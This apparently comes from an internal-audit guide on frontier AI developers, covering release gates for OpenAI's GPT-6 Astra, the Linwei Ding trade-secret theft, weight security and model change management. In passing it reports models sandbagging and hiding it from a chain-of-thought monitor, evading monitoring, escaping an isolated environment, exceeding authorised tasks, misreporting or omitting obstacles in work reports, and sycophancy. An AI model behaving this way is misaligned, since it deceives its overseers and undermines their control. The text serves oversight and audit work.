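Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, once the evaluators have reported, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

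GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. Between early August and late September 2026, the company paused work on Astra, restarted it, released the model and then shelved its successor. It explained most of these decisions publicly but attributed the launch decision only to "leadership".

For each decision, auditors would want a file with the evidence available that day, the name of the person who approved it, any objections and the replies to them, the conditions attached, and proof that staff met those conditions before the next step. The proof is the item most likely to be missing, because it doesn't exist yet when the approver signs, and a few weeks later staff have moved on to other work.

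### August: the pause and the restart

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

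The auditors would want the test results as they stood that night and a list of every Astra workload, marked compliant, paused or exempt. They would then compare the list with the computing logs. If the logs showed 40 workloads and the list only 35, the rule had not been applied to five of them.

Auditors would also want a timestamp for the determination. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion "last night", but in its next post it dated the determination to 7 August. The difference of a few hours is harmless here, but it would matter if a deadline ran from the determination, as it does under Anthropic's 30-day rule.

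The next post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), appeared on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It planned to run smaller experiments first to assess the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment. OpenAI published no measure of how much evidence would be enough.

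Other research restarted one workload at a time, after staff had examined whether each could safely resume. Each restart was a small release decision. Auditors could sample 25 restarts and check against the computing logs whether someone had approved each one before the workload ran again.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, explained that new safety and security requirements were in place. That explanation leaves out the alignment evidence, which had been one of the conditions ten days earlier. The evidence may well have existed, since the same post reports good alignment results for Astra. The auditors would look for a document, dated no later than 28 August, that addresses each of the three conditions. Without one, they would report that OpenAI had dropped a condition without deciding to, even if the run was safe.

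In September a model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had designed to be isolated. ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. This doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake. If staff met every condition for the restart, the conditions might have been too weak, and the company would have to write stricter ones. If staff skipped a condition, the company would have to enforce the existing ones. Only the file can show which happened.

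OpenAI has since raised its own standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called these cases an aspiration, so an auditor could not fault the August restart for lacking one. But training resumed three days after the post, and an auditor could fairly ask what documentation existed by then.

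### September: the Critical rating and the launch

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Its experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and both attacks succeeded.

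In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release but said a new round of attempts to break them was still under way. At the launch two days later, it said it had performed new rounds. The auditors would ask whether the leaders approved the release before or after they had the results. If the approval depended on the results, somebody should have confirmed them before the launch.

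For the launch on 3 September, an internal Safeguards Report went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation to the leadership. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a public summary of that report, and internal auditors could read the full version. They would check that it gave the leaders the less comfortable results that OpenAI disclosed elsewhere in the card:

- Testers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the cases, against nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
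- The UK AI Security Institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, meaning with tools and over many steps.
- OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour cannot automatically pause some requests that developers send through its programming interface.

There was also evidence in the model's favour. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in and run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) told the public about both the improved alignment and the weaker monitoring on launch day, and the company's leaders needed at least as much information.

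The evidence on the rating itself also conflicted. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts reported success against hardened systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating. The file should still explain how OpenAI weighed the two results, because someone may be tempted to choose the less cautious rating the next time results conflict.

OpenAI kept editing the card after the launch. On 9 September it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Both changes made the card more accurate, but an auditor cannot learn from the current version what the leaders knew on 3 September, so the company has to keep a copy of exactly what they read.

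OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Selected organisations had access first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Auditors would treat each expansion of access as a new release and ask what result would have stopped it, because if nothing could have, the staging only delayed the risk by a few days.

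### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and in some tests misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

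The news came on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A refusal at such an awkward moment is better evidence that a release gate works than a long series of approvals, which could equally mean that every model was safe or that nobody ever blocks a release.

The auditors would still want to see the release standard in writing, dated before the test results. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

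The two decisions can be consistent, because GPT-6.2 Astra could be slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra and still much better than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", so the company could presumably run the same test on all three models. The auditors would ask for the three scores and the pass mark in September and in November. If the pass mark had changed, they would ask who changed it and why.

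### Why the auditors do not give a second opinion

Experts in cyberattacks and model behaviour, and the leaders who answer for the result, should judge whether OpenAI was right to release Astra. If the leaders approved the launch without seeing the UK institute's findings, an audit unit could report that. It should not give a second opinion on whether those findings should have stopped the launch. If it did, it would later have to audit a decision it had helped to make, and executives could point to its agreement if the release went wrong.

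A decision can be disastrous even when its file is complete, but the auditors can reduce that risk without making the decision themselves. They can tell the board that it heard only from people who wanted the launch, and recommend that it commission an independent expert review before approving the next model.

### When a partner goes round the gate

The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, before GPT-4 was public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, and that he had been told the two companies' joint safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, so an auditor would treat it as an allegation and try to establish which model the test used and whether any approval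 came before the test began.

As with Anthropic's contractor platforms, the auditors would start by listing every way to access the model, including through partners' systems, and then look for the approval for each one. Starting from the approvals file would miss any test that nobody submitted for approval.

OpenAI's release software can't block a partner that already runs its own copy of a model. The contract therefore has to require approval before any test on the public and give OpenAI's auditors the right to inspect the partner's usage records.

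### Gates for use inside the company

Employees can use a model for weeks before the public hears of it, and a model the company never releases may get no public review. Staff may also give an internal model access to the company's source code and research computers, which no customer could do.

OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Some internal work with Astra had already begun when these stricter rules took effect in August, so auditors would first check whether the company had tested those uses retrospectively or let them continue without testing. They would then compare the date the model passed with the date an employee first used it.

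OpenAI adopted stricter arrangements for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Before expanding internal use of the model, it built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). An auditor could stage a harmless breach and time Control Room's response.

It is less clear who decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and external use) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The auditors would ask which determinations must be reviewed and who makes the others.

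The auditors would also ask what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe internally too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A lower internal bar can be reasonable because a company can watch its own staff's use more closely, but it still has to be in writing. A model that exceeds its authority and misreports its work is poorly suited to unsupervised access to research code.

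### Overrides and emergency exceptions

Every gate needs an emergency bypass for cases such as a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting. An exceptions log records each use of the bypass. It is often the most useful evidence an auditor can get, because it shows which rules staff find hard to follow and who has the power to set them aside. The entries below are invented.

| Rule set aside | Reason given | Approved by | Valid for | What the auditors find |
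|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review before a software change | Attackers were using the flaw that the change fixed | Head of security | Two days | The review took place the next day |
| Monitoring of all tool use | The monitor crashed during a long run | Head of research infrastructure | 24 hours | The run continued unmonitored for nine days |
| Isolation test before a restart | The tester was on leave | Manager of the run | No limit | The manager approved their own request |

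The first exception worked as intended. The second shows why every exception needs an expiry date that the software enforces, and the third shows why nobody should approve their own exception. Auditors would also look for patterns in the log, such as a cluster of exceptions in the week before each launch. If staff set the same rule aside every month, either the rule is impractical or managers do not take it seriously.

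If the system records show three releases without a signed approval and the log has no entries, people are bypassing the approval step without recording it.

Nobody should need permission to pause a model, but restarting one should require the same approval as starting it. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The auditors would therefore search for alerts that stayed open for more than 30 minutes while the model kept working.

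### Rating release decisions

**Worst credible harm** is very high. A wrong approval could expose the public to the harms in OpenAI's own scenarios for Astra, which include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

Release decisions change within weeks. From 3 September to 17 November, OpenAI launched one version of Astra, shelved the next and launched a third, adding new reviews along the way.

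The Safety Advisory Group takes part in the decisions, so it cannot independently check them. Outside testers examine the model and its safeguards, but this does not show whether staff met the conditions attached to an approval. For any model that might be Critical, the audit unit should check the file at each gate before the model reaches the next one, and read the exceptions log every month.

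## Protecting model weights and secrets: the theft of Google's AI files by an employee

A release gate protects the public only while the developer controls every copy of the model, because a thief could run stolen weights without the safeguards. The best-documented theft from a frontier developer, by a Google employee, didn't involve weights, but the court records describe in unusual detail which controls the employee got past.

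### What Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, or that by May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan.

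On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the seven espionage counts in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports, but the theft counts stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to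 ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

Reported figures for the size of the theft vary. The indictment puts it at more than 1,000 unique files. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding had transferred over 14,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, and the government later asked the jury to treat 105 documents as trade secrets. These figures probably count different things, such as copies and originals. An auditor would want one figure, taken from the transfer logs.

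### Which controls failed

Google had most of the controls that an auditor would expect to find. The table sets the indictment's account of them against what happened.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose work required it could open the secrets | Ding's work required it |
| Software monitored data leaving the network | It did not stop a year of uploads |
| Logs recorded file transfers | They recorded the uploads, but nobody searched them until late December 2023 |
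| Staff scanned badges at the door, and cameras covered most entrances | A colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days while he was in China |
| Google limited network access from China | Ding uploaded more files from there on 2 December 2023 |
| Contracts barred staff from competing work | Ding kept quiet about it |

The monitoring software missed the first uploads because Ding had changed the form of the files. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a Google security manager's testimony that the copies no longer carried the information that marked them as Google's. An audit that checked only whether the software was running would have found no problem. A better audit would test the software with harmless documents in several altered forms and measure how many it recognises.

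Google's response to its first warning was a more serious weakness. It detected the December upload within six days, and an investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google left his network access in place. Prosecutors showed at trial that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and therefore after he signed the statement. Google suspended his access around 29 December, once it learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing, and only then searched his transfer history and found the earlier uploads.

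The evidence had been in the logs for as long as 19 months. An auditor could review the last 20 cases in which staff moved confidential files without permission and check how far back the investigators searched, whether they suspended access while they investigated, and whether they accepted the employee's word that the files were gone.

Google had an alert for accounts that appeared to be in two places, such as when someone logged in from abroad on the same day their badge opened a door in California. It is unclear from the indictment whether the alert went off in December. Auditors could stage such a mismatch with a volunteer's account and see who responds. They should also not treat a badge scan as proof that the badge's owner was in the building.

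The trial left open how many people could read the documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that staff did not understand the labelling system. A document is legally a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, and the jury convicted Ding despite these arguments. But "reasonable" is too weak a standard for an auditor, since Google's measures met it and still failed to stop the theft. Exporting the permission list for each document would have shown within a day how many employees had access.

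### Documents are not weights

The case is weak evidence of how well Google protects its models. The indictment concerns chips, systems and software, and a company may guard its weights far more tightly than its design documents. The harm is also uncertain. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan in October 2026 and maintains that it knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it.

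No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of weights that it meant to keep secret. The closest known cases are leaks by people outside the company who had received the weights legitimately. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights were on a public file-sharing network about a week later. In 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral acknowledged that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

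The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Google took more than a year to notice that its secrets had been stolen.

### RAND's five levels

Developers often describe their security on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and proposes a set of controls for each of the scale's five levels, which are defined by the strongest attacker that the defences should usually stop.

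| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

An employee like Ding is a level 3 threat on RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly level 2 security for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. A developer could therefore follow the level 2 recommendation and still be open to theft by its own staff. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists types of control, including access management and independent security audits, but doesn't place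 them on RAND's scale.

Since May 2025, Anthropic's security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning roughly employees who already have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. This definition is based on access rather than skill, so an engineer who copied weights as simply as Ding copied documents could fall outside the standard. The main revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy up to version 3.4 have not restored the coverage. Auditors should also check the latest Risk Report for the company's current claims.

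Auditors can't fault Anthropic for not meeting a standard it never adopted, but they can tell the board how many employees the exclusion covers. Directors might accept the risk if it covers 15 people but not if it covers 600.

### What a weight-security audit covers

The auditors first list where the weights are stored. Copies usually exist in many places, such as saved versions from training, backups, the servers that answer customers, researchers' working copies, and machines that belong to cloud companies or other suppliers. The auditors can search storage for files with the same fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. But the fingerprint changes if somebody compresses the model or trains it a little further, so they should also search for unusually large files and for computing jobs that wrote weights to disk.

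For each copy, the auditors list every person and program that can read it, including administrators, who can often open any file on a system without appearing on the file's access list.

**Approval by two people.** No one should be able to copy weights alone. To test this, the auditors can watch an authorised employee try it with a dummy file. They also check whether one administrator could switch the rule off. Finally, they check how long approvers take, because someone who approved 300 requests in a year, each within five seconds, wasn't reading them.

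Model weights are large, so limiting outgoing data can slow their theft. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. If the company lets only 50 gigabytes a day leave the protected area, the theft takes 40 days, which gives the security team more time to notice. The cap has to apply to all accounts and destinations combined, or a thief could divide the file among them. Auditors can test it by trying to send out a large file of random numbers. A cap like this would probably not have stopped Ding, because documents are small, so research secrets also need stricter limits on who can read them.

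**Insiders.** Google relied on Ding to declare his outside work, and he did not. For staff who can read weights, auditors could check whether the company compares such declarations with public company registers, where the law allows it. The checks should depend on a person's access, not nationality, because checks that single out one group would miss risks from everyone else. The Wire China also mentions the "China Initiative", a set of mostly failed prosecutions of US academics of Chinese origin, which rights groups criticised.

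Access should end when a person leaves or changes jobs. If a person with access to model weights resigns, somebody should also review what they transferred in the months before.

### A worked test

The simplest useful test compares the accounts that can read a model's weights with the company's job records. In an invented example, the access system lists 84 accounts that can read the weights of the company's most capable model.

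| Who holds the account | Accounts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff whose job requires access, with an approval on file | 61 | 0 |
| Current staff who have moved to other work | 9 | 9 |
| Former staff | 4 | 4 |
| Contractors | 6 | 1, whose contract has expired |
| Programs | 4 | 1, whose responsible employee has left |
| **Total** | **84** | **15** |

The auditors then look for causes. Three of the former employees left this month, and their accounts may still be open because the payroll office enters departures at month-end. The fourth left 70 days ago, so that delay doesn't explain that case. None of the nine employees who changed jobs lost access, probably because the personnel system notifies the security system of departures but not transfers. Removing the 15 accounts would fix today's list, but the company would have a similar list next year unless it also repaired the connection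 between the two systems.

Next the auditors compare the list of 84 accounts with the access log. Over the past quarter, 57 accounts read the weights, and 55 of them are on the list. The other two belong to storage administrators, so the list is incomplete and the auditors have to count everyone with the same powers. The remaining 29 accounts on the list did not read the weights in that time, and their owners may not need access. If one of the four former employees' accounts read the weights after its owner left, the auditors tell the security team that day instead of waiting for the report.

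Ding would have passed this test, because he was a current employee in the right job and had permission to read what he took. The reconciliation reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but the company has to rely on two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and monitoring to guard against those who still have access.

### What security certificates leave out

A chief information security officer may object that outside firms already check all this. Many technology companies have a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls, or an ISO 27001 certificate, which shows that the company runs a recognised system for managing information security. Auditors can rely on these for ordinary matters such as password rules.

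The company chooses what a SOC 2 report covers, so a report on the product that customers use may leave out the research computers where staff train the next model. The auditors should compare the report's scope statement with their inventory of copies of the weights. If the weights are in 14 places and the report covers three, it offers no assurance about the other 11.

Neither document shows that a company can withstand an attacker of a particular strength, so a company at RAND's level 2 could hold both. Sampling is another weakness. If 400 people left the company last year and ten of them could read weights, an outside auditor who checks 25 leavers at random will miss all ten about half the time. An internal auditor can pick out those ten and check each of them.

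### Keeping the audit from adding a new risk

Giving auditors access to the weights would make theft easier, and they rarely need it, because the access lists, logs and settings contain most of the evidence. Where possible, an employee searches these records while the auditor watches. The auditor writes the search and checks the number of results against another record, so that the employee can't leave something out.

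If auditors need their own account, it should be read-only, expire when the fieldwork ends, and appear in the same inventory as everyone else's. The security team should review how the auditors used it, so that the auditors aren't checking their own activity.

The auditors' notes need as much protection as the logs, because a thief could use a list of controls that don't work. The notes should stay on the company's restricted systems, and only a few directors and the managers who have to fix the problems should get the full report. The rest of the board can read a version that says how serious each problem is and when it is due to be fixed, without the technical details.

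Management could misuse these precautions to keep auditors away from an embarrassing system. If the security team refuses access, it should offer another way to obtain the same evidence. If no alternative is good enough, the chief audit executive should tell the board which copies of the weights nobody has checked.

### Rating the protection of weights and secrets

**Worst credible harm** is very high. The developer can't recall stolen weights, and a criminal group or state could use a model with Critical cyber capability against hospitals or power grids for years. No theft of this kind has been confirmed, but each step has happened separately. An insider removed secrets for a year without being noticed, and weights have leaked from people who were allowed to hold them.

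The list of people with access changes every week as staff join, move and leave, while storage systems and networks usually change over months. The reconciliation is simple enough to automate and run weekly. A full audit of the controls should take place at least once a year, and again whenever the company moves its weights to a new data centre.

Most developers have only partial assurance, because certificates often leave out the research systems. The audit unit should start with the inventory of copies of model weights and secrets, because nobody can test the protection of an unlisted copy.

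## Changes to models already in use: OpenAI's GPT-4o update and xAI's Grok prompt edits

A developer can approve a model properly, guard every copy of its weights, and still give the public something nobody approved, because staff keep changing a model after its release. They train it further, rewrite its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's text), alter its default settings and move it to different chips. Auditors of ordinary software have long examined this kind of work, which they call change management.

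### Change management in ordinary software

The internal audit profession's current guide to change management is the IIA's *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026). The 3rd edition defines change management as the systematic handling of updates, fixes and upgrades to live systems.

Suppose a bank wants to change how its software calculates overdraft fees. An employee files a request that states the change and the reason for it. Somebody rates the risk, which determines how much checking follows. A programmer writes the new code and tests it in a copy of the live system, which should match the real one as closely as possible. A colleague who did not write the code approves it, and a third person installs it, so that nobody can release their own code alone. The new version goes to 1 percent of customers, then 10 percent, then everyone. Staff keep the old version ready in case they need to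 switch back, which is called a rollback. Afterwards they review whether the change did what the request promised.

Most organisations have a process like this, as the IIA observes, and the useful question is whether staff follow it for every change.

### Why chatbots are harder to change safely

The bank can work out the right fee by hand and compare it with the software's result. But most conversations with a chatbot have no single right answer, and one sentence in the system prompt applies to all of them, including those on subjects the editor never thought about. Reading the edit does not reveal its effect either. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

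A short edit to a system prompt can make a model's work worse, though a bank might reasonably rate a one-line edit as minor. In April 2026 Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the replies shorter. Anthropic disclosed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that this hurt the quality of the code and that one evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop.

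Retraining, by contrast, can change a huge number of weights at once. Reviewers can't read the difference between the old and new versions, so they have only the tests to go by.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

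The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI did test the combined version before the launch.

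| Check | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Standard question sets on subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good | None was designed to track sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it | It lacked signals that would show flattery in enough detail |
| Experts chatting with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | The company launched anyway |
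| Safety evaluations | OpenAI reports no failure | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |

OpenAI later described the decision to overrule the testers as "the wrong call". An auditor could disagree, since a vague feeling is a weak reason to stop a launch, but the testers' doubts were a reason to look further. The auditors would check whether anybody wrote the doubts down, who answered them, and whether staff spent an afternoon asking the model for opinions on bad ideas.

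The missing test for sycophancy would have been easier to find in advance. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. An auditor with no knowledge of machine learning could list every principle in that document and ask which test covers each one.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and mentioned neither the testers' doubts nor the missing test. The fuller account followed within days. Willison (2025), a software developer, had criticised the first as thin and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. A director who saw only the first would have learned of a training problem but not of the problem with how the company approved updates.

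OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. Auditors could check the next ten updates for a sycophancy score, an approval of the model's behaviour and a public notice, each with a date. They could do little to check the promise of an extra trial phase "in some cases", because OpenAI did not define the cases.

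### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In mid-May 2025 it repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

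xAI announced remedies, which IT-Online lists in the company's own words. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for software code, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a change in upstream code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to its statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The change restored old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists. The change was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt.

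The May remedies did not cover this fault well. Requiring review of prompt edits does not help if a programmer can change the prompt through the code that assembles it. Publishing the prompt presumably did not help either, since outsiders would have seen the official text without the old instructions that the code had added. The fault lasted 16 hours from 11 p.m., until 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI noticed the bad replies that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours afterwards. An auditor would ask who on the monitoring team was on duty that night and whether they had the authority to switch Grok off.

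The cause is also less clear than xAI's statement suggests. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI changed the published prompt to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed that line on 8 July, according to NPR. The weekend edit and the old instructions took effect within days of each other, so each could have contributed. xAI says it ran experiments to isolate the lines responsible. The auditors would check whether those experiments tested the weekend edit both alone and together with the old instructions.

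On 21 July a bipartisan group of senators and representatives wrote to xAI to ask what checks it had introduced since May and what tests it ran before updates (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). An internal auditor could have asked both questions in June, before xAI treated the May incident as closed, and also asked which programs can insert text into Grok's prompt.

### Faults that users noticed before the developer did

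GPT-4o and Grok misbehaved so visibly that their developers reacted within days. In August 2025 users complained for weeks that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic at first could not distinguish these reports from ordinary grumbling. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) identifies three faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests went to servers set up for a different version of the service. This affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made it much worse. At the peak, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers.
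- On 25 August a faulty setting made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- New code deployed in the same week exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the bug, and Anthropic removed it in the belief that it had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and tried its changes on small groups of users first. The evaluations did not show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

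Averaging also explains some of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 70 percent of test tasks, but only 50 percent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of requests go to those servers, the average falls by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points, so nobody would notice the fall. If staff sent all 1,000 tasks to the wrong servers, the score would drop by 20 points, making the fault obvious. Auditors should therefore ask for separate results for each type of server.

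A similar episode followed in spring 2026, with six weeks of complaints about the quality of Claude Code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep forgetting its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and on 16 April it added an instruction about shorter replies. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Many employees were also using a different build from the one customers had, so their own use did not reveal the bug.

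OpenAI found the same weakness in Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team moved all employees to the setup customers use, deleted more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and planned to delete 80 more. Ten such switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. The team found several small faults and no single large cause.

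A change can also spread beyond the users it was meant for. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of those mentioning goblins, but the habit also grew in responses without it. GPT-5.5 had the habit despite never offering the personality, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Staff added an instruction to Codex to suppress it. The goblin habit was harmless, but a dangerous one could spread the same way, so a change recorded as affecting only Nerdy users also needs testing on everyone else.

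### What the auditors test

The auditors first capture the complete text and settings that each product sends to the model and compare them, character by character, with the approved version. The Codex team made a similar comparison of the raw input to its models across several months of software versions and found two stray line breaks, which turned out not to matter. At xAI, the same comparison on the night of 7 July would have shown the old instructions. The comparison needs no judgement, so a program can run it every hour.

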